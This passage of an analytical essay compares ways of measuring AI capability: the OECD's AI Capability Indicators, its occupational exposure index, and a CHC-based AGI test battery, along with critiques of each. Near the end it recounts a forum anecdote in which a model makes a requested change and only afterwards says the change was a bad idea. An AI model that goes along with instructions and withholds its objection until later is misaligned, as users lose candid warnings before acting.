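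The scales are also inconsistent about hallucination. On the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, a system overcomes hallucination at level 5. The language scale also puts critical thinking at level 5, but the metacognition scale puts critical evaluation of a system's own knowledge at level 3. A model that rarely stated anything false and knew when it was unsure would meet a level 3 requirement in one domain and a level 5 requirement in two others.

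The OECD attributes the mismatch to different views of how hard the problem is to fix, and says it may need to harmonise the scales. The mismatch may have arisen partly because the metacognition team was rating tasks, while the other teams were predicting technological progress. Checking one's own answer to a simple factual question is much easier than never inventing a fact on any subject, so a single level for "overcoming hallucination" would be too crude. The descriptors could instead specify how often a system may hallucinate and on what kinds of question.

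### What the peer review could check

The OECD's peer review in late 2024 involved 25 researchers from AI, psychology and education. *Overall reviewers* considered whether the framework was comprehensive, and *domain-specific reviewers* assessed individual scales in their own fields. The group was large for a peer review but small for nine scales, since even if all 25 had been domain reviewers with one scale each, there would have been fewer than three per scale on average. The OECD's acknowledgements thank 33 people for reviews or advice, including the intelligence researcher Phillip Ackerman and the roboticist Henrik Christensen.

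Their feedback led to changes in the beta version. The review also identified limitations that the OECD left for later editions:

- *Missing tests.* The OECD plans to identify the levels where benchmarks are inadequate, hold a workshop on them in 2026 and begin developing new tests in 2027.
- *Coverage.* The nine scales may leave out capabilities that matter, and the OECD expects to add some.
- *Structure.* Capabilities overlap, the scales use benchmarks inconsistently, and they do not account for groups of AI systems that work together. The OECD promises to refine all of this.
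- *Human comparisons.* The OECD wants to compare AI with average people or with experts consistently, or else to vary the comparison on purpose.
- *Ageing.* AI changes faster than the OECD publishes reports. It planned a first update for early 2026, followed by regular reviews and a public store of performance measures.

The technical report, published in November 2025, details the methods behind each scale. According to the OECD, it also addresses initial feedback from computer scientists and policy makers. The OECD mostly answers the limitations above with plans for future work. That is reasonable for a beta, though some of these limitations may also affect its analysis of occupations.

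To supplement the small teams, the OECD also planned a monthly survey of a standing panel of experts. The panel would give its views on statements about what AI can do, particularly where public benchmarks provide no evidence. The survey is modelled on a University of Chicago panel that regularly asks economists for their opinions. Short statements should be less work than the 113 test questions that tired the experts in the earlier trials, though the OECD will again have to ensure that everyone interprets them the same way.

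Peer review works well for checking coverage and clarity. A roboticist can notice that a scale ignores the sense of touch, and a teacher can point out that a descriptor makes no sense to anyone outside computer science. Reviewers can also say that a level seems too easy. The OECD accepts that many researchers may disagree with its judgements about AI in 2024 or with how the scales distribute capabilities across levels.

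Comments of this kind cannot establish reliability. For that, the OECD would have to give two panels the same descriptors and the same evidence, keep them apart and compare their ratings. Simple agreement would be a poor measure, because nearly every rating is a 2 or a 3. Suppose each panel gives five domains a 2 and four a 3. They would agree on about 51% of the domains by chance alone ((5/9)² + (4/9)²). If they actually agree on seven of the nine, or 78%, that sounds impressive. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for agreement between raters, corrects for chance:

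κ = (0.78 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.55

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement, so these panels would be only a little over halfway between the two. Nine ratings are also too few for a precise estimate. The vision team's 120 applications would be a much better test if a second team rated them on the scale without knowing the first team's ratings.

Reviewers also cannot tell from a descriptor whether a rating predicts performance. To find out, researchers could collect tasks that the teams had never seen, ask experts to assign each one to a level, and give the tasks to an AI system. A system rated at level 3 should succeed at most tasks up to that level and fail many of those above it. If it often failed at level 2, either the rating or the order of the levels would be wrong. Problem solving would be a good place to start, because Forbus and Kyllonen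 have already identified several benchmarks for every level of their scale.

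## The OECD's ratings of AI and their use in comparing AI with jobs

The OECD's experts completed their ratings in November 2024. The table lists the ratings, the systems that achieved them and, where the OECD gives it, the level that language models reached on their own.

| Domain | Level | Systems that earned the rating | Language models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o | 3 |
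| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program | 2 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models and related generative AI | 3 |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | – |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planners and model checkers | 1 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced language models | 2 |
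| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in controlled factory settings | – |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots; industrial automation | – |

A robot at level 2 in manipulation can pick up toy blocks from a table and put them in a box, but cannot reliably set the table for a meal, which is a level 3 task. In robotic intelligence, a level 2 robot carries supplies around a hospital, and a level 3 robot would also do the cleaning. Level 3 vision can help a car follow a road and track pedestrians, but cannot cope with large changes in lighting.

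Some of these figures reduce a range to a single number. The team that wrote the metacognition scale rated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3" and AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, below level 3. The overview lists only a 2. Both GPT models were also older than GPT-4o, so part of the evidence was out of date when the experts finished.

### Three ratings and the systems behind them

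The OECD rated language models 3 in language, but nearly gave them a 2 because of their weak reasoning and hallucinations. With a 2, AI would fall short of every job that needs level 3 language.

In problem solving, the experts ranked language models below symbolic AI, an older technology that uses explicit rules and logic instead of patterns learned from data. To plan deliveries with a symbolic planner, someone first lists the trucks, the parcels and the permitted actions, such as loading a parcel onto a truck in the same place. The program then searches for a sequence of actions that gets every parcel to its destination. It can do this better than a person and uses only the trucks listed, but it needs someone to describe the problem in the right form first. A language model can work from a plain English description, which is a level 3 capability, but the experts considered its answers too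 unreliable. They thought the same of the preview of o1, an early model designed to reason at length before answering.

Even the symbolic systems' rating of 2 is doubtful. The OECD's description of level 1 covers problems stated as logical constraints and gives planning and scheduling as typical tasks. Level 2 requires a system to combine calculation with looser reasoning about space and time, and to predict how a situation might develop. A system that plans deliveries seems to fit level 1 better. The OECD justifies the higher rating by saying that symbolic systems are superhuman in narrow domains such as logistics, but elsewhere it associates that kind of superhuman performance with the bottom of its scales.

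The creativity rating is based on AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017. AlphaZero learned games such as chess and shogi by playing against itself, and found strong strategies that surprised human players. Level 3 requires output that is valuable, new and surprising, and one of the OECD's examples is winning video games with unexpected strategies. But the level's description also covers integrating ideas across domains, and AlphaZero cannot do the other examples, which are winning an argument in a political debate and composing an installation of art and music.

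The experts put language models at level 2 because the models learn from what people have already written. The scale's developers were a little more generous, and saw novelty and surprise in recent general-purpose models and image generators. A European Union website's summary of the OECD technical report lists creativity among the areas where AI lags, although creativity has one of the four highest ratings.

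Each rating describes the best systems in one domain, and no single machine reached the rated level in all nine. GPT-4o had no body, AlphaZero could not read text, and a factory robot arm could do little beyond the task it was built for. The OECD acknowledges that capabilities shown in narrow applications may not be easy to combine in one general system.

### How the ratings have aged

The problem-solving rating is now the most out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November OpenAI released AI solutions to two major open problems in optimisation, which the researcher Sophie Huiberts describes in *The poly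 Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). One is a new kind of algorithm for linear programming, a standard method of finding the best plan when resources are limited. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, came in the same month.

These results are hard to reconcile with a level 1 rating for language models. Mathematicians state conjectures using established concepts, and solving problems stated that way is a level 2 capability. The old objection that the models are too brittle is also weaker here because Lean rejects a proof with an invented step, though the objection still applies where answers aren't checked.

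The proofs give only limited support for a rating above 2, because the higher levels depend mainly on how much work it takes to turn a messy situation into a well-defined problem, and a conjecture is well defined from the start. A school word problem about trains or apples is a level 3 task, so it ranks above a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for 35 years. AI had already become good at word problems, so a new panel would probably give it at least a 3. But a mathematical proof is no evidence that AI can work out what people intend or make ethical decisions, which level 3 also covers, or that it can notice a problem in a complicated social setting before anyone has described it, which is part of level 4.

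The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* describes a hypothetical pandemic in which AI is at the midpoint of the problem-solving scale. The AI detects the disease, runs experiments in dozens of robotic laboratories and proposes a treatment, while people handle the ethical decisions and the co-operation between governments. So on the OECD's account, AI can make scientific discoveries when it is only halfway up the scale.

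Tests on freelance work are better evidence for the middle of the scale. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real projects of the kind that clients pay freelancers to do. An agent's score is the share of projects in which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

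Clients usually describe what they want in everyday language, so the agent has to work out what the problem is before solving it. Level 3 includes this skill, and the range of professional work in the index is relevant to level 4. The rise is therefore strong evidence of progress on the descriptors that the proofs barely test. It does not establish a level 4 rating, because the OECD requires consistent and reliable performance and the best agent still fails more than half of the projects. A failed project also does not show which capability was missing.

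The proofs also bear on the creativity rating. In its 2025 report on the ratings, the OECD wrote that language models could not produce work substantially different from existing human knowledge, but a proof of an open conjecture is such work. The published rating might still not change, because AI already had a 3 for AlphaZero and a language model that matched AlphaZero would not raise it. The proofs do not meet level 5, which requires a system to choose its own goals, because people had posed these problems years before.

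The scale for knowledge, learning and memory lists scientific research as a typical task at level 5, and household chores and support for elderly people at level 4. AI has now done important mathematical research, but producing a proof does not show that a system can keep learning from its experience, the main requirement of level 4. A panel might therefore rate AI at 5 if it went by the typical tasks, but keep it at 3 if it went by the descriptors.

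The proofs and the freelance projects are done entirely on computers, so they do not test manipulation or robotic intelligence. They also cover little of the social interaction scale. Its level 4 tasks include attracting a waiter's attention and deciding when to interrupt a group, and a remote freelancer rarely has to do either.

### What became of the planned updates

The OECD expected its ratings to become outdated and planned to publish the first update at the beginning of 2026. In June 2026, the project's web page listed no second edition of the ratings, and its newest publication was a measure of how exposed occupations are to AI. No second edition seems to have appeared by early December. Much stronger models have since replaced reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which the OECD had promised to rate in the next edition.

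In June 2025, the OECD launched a benchmark repository alongside the beta indicators. It is a website where researchers can submit tests of the capabilities that the scales cover. The OECD and its experts then decide which tests are suitable for future ratings. Such a repository makes it easier to update the ratings, but somebody still has to judge what the test results mean for each level.

The OECD had also planned the monthly expert survey and the workshop on missing tests for 2026, along with a review of research plans to help it identify capabilities close to a breakthrough. In June 2026, the project's page mentioned neither survey results nor a workshop. The OECD may have been working on both without announcing it, but there is no public sign that either has affected the ratings.

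A monthly survey of this sort is feasible, because another organisation already runs one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The first three surveys covered general AI progress, scientific discovery, and the adoption and social effects of AI. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers. By contrast, the OECD struggled to recruit 33 new experts for a single survey in its earlier trials.

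The OECD's panel would judge what AI can do now, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute asks for predictions that can be checked later, such as the share of American work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. The median expert predicted 18%.

For many of these predictions, experts give both a central estimate and a range. On work hours, for example, the typical expert saw a 75% chance that the figure would be at least 9%. The ranges let the researchers separate each expert's uncertainty from disagreement between experts, and each accounts for about half of the total variation. The OECD's earlier ratings of test questions mixed the two, since an average of 50% could mean that everyone was unsure, or that half the panel was certain AI could answer the question and half was certain it could not.

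One prediction came true about a year after the paper, when an AI-assisted proof solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven mathematical problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. The median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%, and another quarter above 81%. If the chance were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean only about 6% a year. The early success counts in favour of the more optimistic experts, though a single case cannot show that 60% was wrong.

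The OECD could copy this panel's practice of asking for ranges and written reasons, but it could not simply reuse the panel's answers. Unlike a forecast about a prize problem, the question of whether today's robots can interpret body language at level 3 has no clear outcome that will settle it. To answer such a question, the OECD would need its own experts, clear definitions and a way to check that the experts agree.

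### Comparing the ratings with occupations

The OECD published its AI exposure measure on 26 May 2026. The 2025 technical report had included an "AI Catch-Up Index" that linked the indicators to data on occupations. The new measure compares what an occupation requires in each of the nine domains with what AI can do, and expresses the difference as an AI Capability Gap index, where a small gap means high exposure. The OECD intends the measure for thinking about the next 5 to 10 years.

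The first step is to give each occupation a required level in every domain. In 2025 the OECD proposed that people who know the jobs read the level descriptors and judge which level a representative sample of occupations and tasks requires. AI and statistical methods would then extend those judgements to everything in O*NET and ESCO. The OECD does not say in its summary of the finished measure whether it followed this plan. This matters because a language model that rates a job from a short description could make the same mistakes as human raters who had little other information.

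The second step is to subtract. The OECD's summary does not include the formula, but the simplest one that fits its description is:

Gap = Σ max(0, required level − AI level)

The sum runs over the nine domains. The zero means that a surplus in one domain cannot make up for a shortfall in another, which is sensible because writing fluently does not help a robot lift a patient.

The published results are consistent with a total of this kind but not with a simple average. AI is rated at least 2 out of 5 in every domain, so its shortfall in any domain, and therefore the average shortfall, can be at most 3, but some groups of occupations have a gap of about 6. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* also refers to a "total gap index". The OECD may still weight some domains more heavily than others.

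School teaching is an example of how the calculation works. One of a teacher's tasks in O*NET is to adapt teaching methods and materials to students' needs and interests. The OECD tentatively assigned levels to this task in three domains. Explaining things clearly to children of different backgrounds and abilities requires level 5 language. Responding to their emotions and keeping them motivated requires level 5 social interaction. Working out why a child is stuck and what to do about it requires level 4 problem solving.

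| Domain | Level required | AI in November 2024 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total for three domains | | | 7 |

If AI rose by one level in language and in problem solving, the total gap would fall to 5, and social interaction would account for more than half of it. This suggests that AI could take over some preparation of materials well before it could manage a class. The OECD expects that where AI has only some of the capabilities a job needs, people will often work with it and supply the rest.

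The figures for whole groups of occupations come from InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026), which covers the OECD's analysis of roughly 900 occupations:

| Group of occupations | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

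Digital Watch lists the same four groups, in the same order, as the most exposed. Billing clerks, file clerks and data entry keyers have gaps at or near zero. Firefighters, judges, psychiatrists and chief executives, whose work combines several capabilities that AI lacks, are at the other end.

The teaching figure of 5.8 is lower than the 7 for a single task, even though it covers nine domains and the 7 covers only three. The comparison is rough, because the group contains many occupations besides school teachers, and adapting lessons may be one of the hardest things teachers do. The difference may also arise because the OECD lowered its tentative levels or used a different formula.

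A total of this kind is only a rough guide, because the steps between levels have no fixed size and the domains overlap. For example, the social understanding that a youth worker needs appears in the scales for social interaction, problem solving and, to some extent, language. This overlap may partly explain why community and social service has the largest gap. The order of the groups is still plausible, but the totals do not establish that AI is eight times further from social work than from office work.

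The OECD describes the index as a comparison with "current" AI, but the only ratings it had published by May 2026 were from November 2024. Unless the team used newer, unreleased ratings, the index reflected AI as it stood 18 months before publication.

This delay probably affects some jobs much more than others. InvestmentNews reports that if AI's cognitive capabilities rose by one level, high exposure would spread to computer and mathematical occupations, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. The proofs and freelance projects of 2026 suggest that much of this rise has already happened, at least in problem solving, but they give no reason to change the ratings for robots. The published index therefore probably understates how exposed programmers and analysts are compared with factory workers and cooks.

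### What a capability gap does not predict

According to Digital Watch, the OECD presents the index as a measure of potential exposure, not a prediction of automation or job losses. Costs, regulation, how organisations divide up work and people's willingness to use AI all affect whether jobs are automated or lost. InvestmentNews makes a stronger claim, introducing the results as showing that clerical workers face the risk of displacement "now".

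A gap of zero means that AI systems, taken together, reach the level the job requires in every domain, but a firm may still be unable to buy one machine that does the job. Replacing a clerk who answers customers, files paper documents and spots odd-looking invoices might take a language model, a vision system and a robot. The firm would also have to connect them, and someone would have to take responsibility for their mistakes.

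Evidence from workplaces supports the OECD's caution. OECD's *The employment impact of AI* draws on its 2026 surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries, and finds no sign of widespread job displacement by AI so far. Few firms said AI had played a major part in reducing their staff. The risk seems greater for people at the start of their careers, those with low skills and those who work for large employers. A gap index for an occupation cannot show differences by career stage or employer size, because it gives a trainee bookkeeper at a large firm the same score as an experienced one at a small firm.

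Employment in a job can also grow when AI gets better at it. InvestmentNews reports that Jeffrey Roach, chief economist of the American firm LPL Financial, cites the example of diagnostic imaging centres. These centres are hiring because lower costs raised demand, although many people expected them to cut staff as AI took over the analysis of scans. In bookkeeping, demand has fallen. An index of capabilities does not measure how many more scans or accounts customers would want at a lower price, so it could not have predicted the difference.

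Exposure does not reliably predict who uses AI, either. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked a representative sample of American workers which tasks they used generative AI for. They found that exposure scores explain some of the variation in use between occupations and tasks, but far from all of it. The first version of their paper came out a month before the OECD's measure, so the finding is about earlier scores, but its most important lesson probably applies to the new measure too. In most of the occupations and tasks where people use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers use it, even though those doing very similar work have the same exposure.

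## Scoring AI with a test battery based on a theory of human intelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues give AI systems a long series of tests and add up the points, whereas the OECD asks experts to judge which level AI has reached. Their October 2025 paper, *A Definition of AGI*, defines AGI as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and deep as those of a well-educated adult. A system that scores 100% on the test battery meets this definition.

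The battery covers ten broad abilities based on CHC theory, each worth 10 points. These are divided into narrower abilities with their own points, which a system earns by reaching a pass mark. For example, a system can earn the 2 points for arithmetic by scoring above 95% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. In speech recognition, it gets 2 points for transcribing clear recordings as accurately as people do, and 2 more if it can also cope with background noise. Developers sometimes train models on questions very similar to those in a test, so the authors tell testers to also try reworded or similar questions.

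### From a broad ability to points

For example, "on-the-spot reasoning", the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, is worth 10 points. Four of these are for induction, which means working out the rule behind a set of observations. The test for induction is Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which each question shows a grid of patterns with one missing. The test-taker has to find the rule that connects the patterns and choose the pattern that completes the grid.

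The battery uses two private sets of these questions, each in two forms, one with pictures and one with verbal descriptions. The score for each form depends on the system's average percentile among people across the two sets. A system below the 50th percentile gets 0 points, one between the 50th and the 90th gets 1, and one at the 90th or above gets 2.

GPT-5 earned 2 of the 4 points, probably both on the verbal form. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja (also an author of the definition) and Hiscott (2025) report that AI models do worse than most people on the pictures. Given the same problems in words, the best models score 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models' main difficulty is seeing the patterns, not reasoning about them. They also cite an engineer who enlarged some of Chollet's ARC puzzles without changing their logic and found that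 models did much worse. Poor vision can therefore lower a system's reasoning score.

GPT-5 also earned full marks for deduction (2 points), theory of mind (2) and planning (1), which brought its reasoning score to 7. It missed the last point, for adaptation, which is measured with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule and is told only whether each choice was right. The rule changes without warning, and a test-taker who makes fewer than 15 errors earns the point.

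### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

| Broad ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Half the marks for culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | – |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | – |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction; adaptation |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | All tasks with sound; most tasks with images |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
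| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Hallucinations; some tests of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning; searching a complex picture; parts of perception and image generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm and music; part of voice quality |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

GPT-5's total is sometimes given as 58% because a summary table in the paper lists 5 points for working memory. The detailed working memory results add up to only 4 points, and the project's website gives the total as 57%.

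The pass marks hide some of the progress between models. Khoja and Hiscott report that on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8% and people averaged 88.9%. A system has to score above 80% on SPACE and on four other tests to earn the 2 points for visual reasoning, so GPT-5's large improvement earned it no points. Similarly, a system that is proficient at four of the five perception tasks gets the same 2 points as one proficient at only one. A newer model that was slightly better at many tasks could therefore gain many points at once.

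### Why memory storage scores zero

In one test of long-term memory storage, the tester introduces several fictional people and, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, asks which one is the botanist. In other tests, the system must recall the plot of a 3,000-word story or repeat a phone number. The tester must ask the questions in a new session, with external tools such as web search switched off.

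Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned any points, because neither learned anything lasting from use. During a conversation, a model can refer back to anything in its context window, the text it can take in at one time, but a new session starts with an empty window. The battery treats the context window as working memory, and the new-session rule prevents the window from counting as long-term storage.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for using a strength to make up for a weakness. Programmers do this when they put an entire codebase into the context window because the model cannot retain it between sessions. This takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails on tasks that accumulate weeks of material. Letting a model search the web to avoid hallucinations is another contortion, so the battery tests hallucination without tools, using SimpleQA, a set of very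 specific factual questions. To earn the 4 points, a system must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of them. According to Khoja and Hiscott, GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30%, though Anthropic's Claude models did much better.

People rely on notes and search engines too, and Hernández-Orallo would let examinees use their normal tools. The battery itself allows web search for questions about current affairs. Banning tools helps testers find out which capability a model lacks, because a search engine can hide a poor memory. But the ban also makes the score a worse guide to how useful a product is, since a customer does not care whether an assistant keeps a shopping list in the model or in a file. The rules are also unclear about products that save notes on a user and load them at the start of each session. A tester could reasonably count those notes as memory or as an external tool, and the choice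 might change the score by up to 10 points.

Khoja and Hiscott think memory storage is the only gap that needs a breakthrough, on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. They expect ordinary research and engineering to close the others. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

### Scores for newer models

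In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and there is no sign of a score for any 2026 model. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's article, Khoja wrote that the latest models had increased his confidence in the forecast, but he gave no scores for them. By contrast, the research group Epoch AI has kept its index of benchmark results up to date, with scores of about 126 for GPT-4 and 162 for Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026. Such an index can reuse existing results, whereas much of the battery needs a person to run the tests and grade the answers.

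An up-to-date score would have been useful in 2026, when people disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* declared that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met the consultancy's own definition of the first stage of AGI. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus objected that such claims confuse high benchmark performance with real-world flexibility. Marcus co-wrote the CHC-based definition, but it cannot settle the question without a score for Astra.

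### Adding up an uneven profile

Adding up points lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. Suppose that system A scores 6 out of 10 in every domain, while system B scores 10 in five domains and 2 in the other five. Their totals are the same, but other rules separate them:

| Rule | Calculation for system B | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 × 10 + 5 × 2 = 60 | 60% | 60% |
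| Geometric mean | Tenth root of (10⁵ × 2⁵) ≈ 4.5 out of 10 | 60% | 45% |
| Minimum | Lowest score is 2 out of 10 | 60% | 20% |

If B scored 0 instead of 2 in one domain, its total would fall only to 58%, but its geometric mean and minimum would both be 0.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the sum overstates progress because mental abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs lasting memory, so a very weak component can hold back the whole system. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with the generalised mean:

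M(p) = ((1/n) × Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score in domain i, n is the number of domains, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest domain score. Fourati averages the results for p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

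GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, and any zero makes the geometric mean zero. Fourati therefore replaces the zero with 0.0001%, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing it with 1% would have given 39%. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish 0.0001% from 1%, so the 16% reflects this arbitrary choice more than GPT-5's abilities. The 24% also depends on the choice to some extent.

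Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% for memory storage. Its ordinary average would rise by 3 points, to 61%, while its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. If a lack of lasting memory is what limits GPT-5, the geometric mean describes the improvement better. To find out, researchers would have to compare the two systems on tasks that need several abilities at once.

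Fourati defends the stricter measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is closer than the 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of Chollet's puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. That agreement now looks like a coincidence. The consultancy IntuitionLabs lists ARC-AGI-2 scores of 83.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in early 2026. On Fourati's measure, a system with full marks in nine domains and none for memory storage would score only about 38%, so unless those models had acquired a lasting memory, their scores on the two measures would differ widely.

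A strict rule is right only if every component is essential. Fourati also applies the geometric mean within domains, which lowers GPT-5's score for auditory processing from 60% to about 1%. GPT-5 could transcribe speech as accurately as people do, but it got no points for rhythm, musical judgement or distinguishing speech sounds. Many people cannot keep a beat, but that does not mean their hearing is nearly useless.

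Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of Fourati's criticism, though they do not seem to have replied to it directly. They warn that a system could score 90% in total but 0% for memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores as well as the total. This is better than using a stricter average, because ten scores are few enough to read and nobody has to decide in advance which weaknesses matter most.

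### Equal weights and a human ceiling

In people, reasoning scores predict results on other mental tests well, which would be a reason to give reasoning extra weight. The same relationship may not hold in AI, so the battery gives every broad ability 10 points. Its authors accept that other weights would be reasonable.

With equal weights, the overall score also depends on how one divides the abilities into domains. Memory fills three of the ten domains and so makes up 30% of the score. If storage and retrieval were a single domain, as they are in some versions of CHC theory, the same answers would give GPT-5 2 out of 10 in that domain and 61% overall, about 4 points higher.

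The battery gives no credit for performance beyond its pass marks. Full marks in mathematics require solving school competition problems and university calculus, and GPT-5 already had all 10 points in 2025. The open conjectures that AI proved in 2026 therefore could not have raised the mathematics score. A model also gets no extra credit for reading much faster than any person. Khoja and Hiscott defend this focus on weaknesses, arguing that a system's closeness to AGI should be judged by where it still falls short of people.

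### Does the score measure generality?

Some critics object that the score measures how much a system resembles a person, not how general it is. Any intelligence looks uneven when it is tested on abilities drawn from a different kind of mind. People would look uneven too if the battery included tasks such as memorising whole encyclopaedias.

The battery can mark down people who clearly have general intelligence. A blind judge would lose all 10 points for visual processing, 4 for visual working memory and 2 for the picture-based Raven's puzzles. The judge could score at most 84%, or zero if the lowest domain score set the total. A low score in one domain therefore does not prove that a mind lacks generality, although it does show something the mind cannot do.

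"A Definition of AGI" is meant to define human-level AI, and it does not present its score as a forecast of automation or a measure of economic value. It also lists other kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including systems that can design pandemic viruses or do AI research without human help. So a system might be dangerous, or transform the economy, at a score well below 100%. This limited purpose is consistent with reading the score as the share of a list of human abilities that a system has matched, but it fits less well with the name "AGI score", which suggests something broader.

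*a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes almost the opposite complaint, that the definition misses something most people have. Its author had a model make a change, then asked whether the change was a good idea, and the model said it was not. The author compares this to a hairdresser who gives customers the haircut they asked for and then tells them they look awful. The battery has no obvious test for the judgement to object beforehand. The author admits that nobody has defined the missing quality precisely, which makes it hard to add to a list of abilities, but testers could at least check whether models object to bad instructions before following them.

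Other objections concern individual test items. To test memory for long videos, for example, the tester shows the film *Wicked* and asks who took credit for making a character levitate. A model trained on a plot summary could answer without watching the film. Many of the knowledge tests are American school examinations with published sample questions, which may be in models' training data. The paper requires checks for memorisation on these examinations, but the film question needs a different remedy, such as using a film that nobody has written about.

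### Comparison with expert ratings

The battery shows more clearly than the OECD's scales what a system had to do to earn its score. Anyone can repeat a digit test or an arithmetic problem with a new model. A reader who disagrees with a score can often look at the test behind it, although the authors keep their Raven's puzzles private. A reader who disagrees with an OECD rating would have to ask why the experts weighed the evidence as they did.

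Grading the battery still requires judgement. A grader has to decide, for example, whether a synthetic voice sounds natural or whether a summary captures the point of a story. The paper describes the battery as a collection of tasks, not a fixed dataset or an automatic evaluation, and predicts that different people will arrive at different scores. Two teams could grade the same model independently to measure how much the totals vary. Until someone does that, a difference of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is more capable.

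Neither method clearly takes less work. The OECD needs specialists for nine fields and a way for them to agree. The battery needs fewer experts, but testers have to show films of up to three hours, hold spoken conversations and resume testing after days of other activity. They would have to repeat much of this for every new model, while the OECD rates the state of the art as a whole.

The OECD's scales cover a wider range of abilities than the battery. The battery leaves out bodily skills, and even its test of moving a pointer uses a virtual mouse, so a system could score 100% without being able to pick up a cup. Social understanding appears only in scattered items, such as recognising facial expressions. The examples are in English and lean towards American culture, whereas the OECD's language scale includes how many languages a system can handle. These omissions may not matter much to someone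 comparing chatbots, but a hospital planning its future staffing would need the OECD's ratings for object manipulation and social interaction, even though those ratings rest more on opinion than on tests.

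## Which people AI is compared with

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult. The same test result could look very good or very bad depending on the group used for comparison. Suppose a language model correctly answers 70 of 100 questions on a test of reading contracts. The human figures below are invented and assume that scores in each group follow a bell curve.

| Comparison group | Average score | Standard deviation | Share scoring below the model | Verdict on the model |
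|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 50 | 15 | 91% | Far better than the average person |
| Well-educated adults | 66 | 12 | 63% | About human level |
| Commercial lawyers | 80 | 8 | 11% | Worse than most professionals |
| The best lawyer tested | 98 | – | – | Not close |

The developer could truthfully advertise that the model beats 91% of people, even though a law firm could find it worse than nearly all of its staff. The choice of group also affects how fast AI seems to improve. If the next version gets 80 questions right, it moves from the 91st to the 98th percentile of all adults, but from the 11th to the 50th percentile of lawyers.

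The lawyers' average also depends on their working conditions. It might be 90 with a whole day and a legal database, or 60 with ten minutes and no reference books. "Human level" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies both the people and the conditions.

### Levels based on skilled adults

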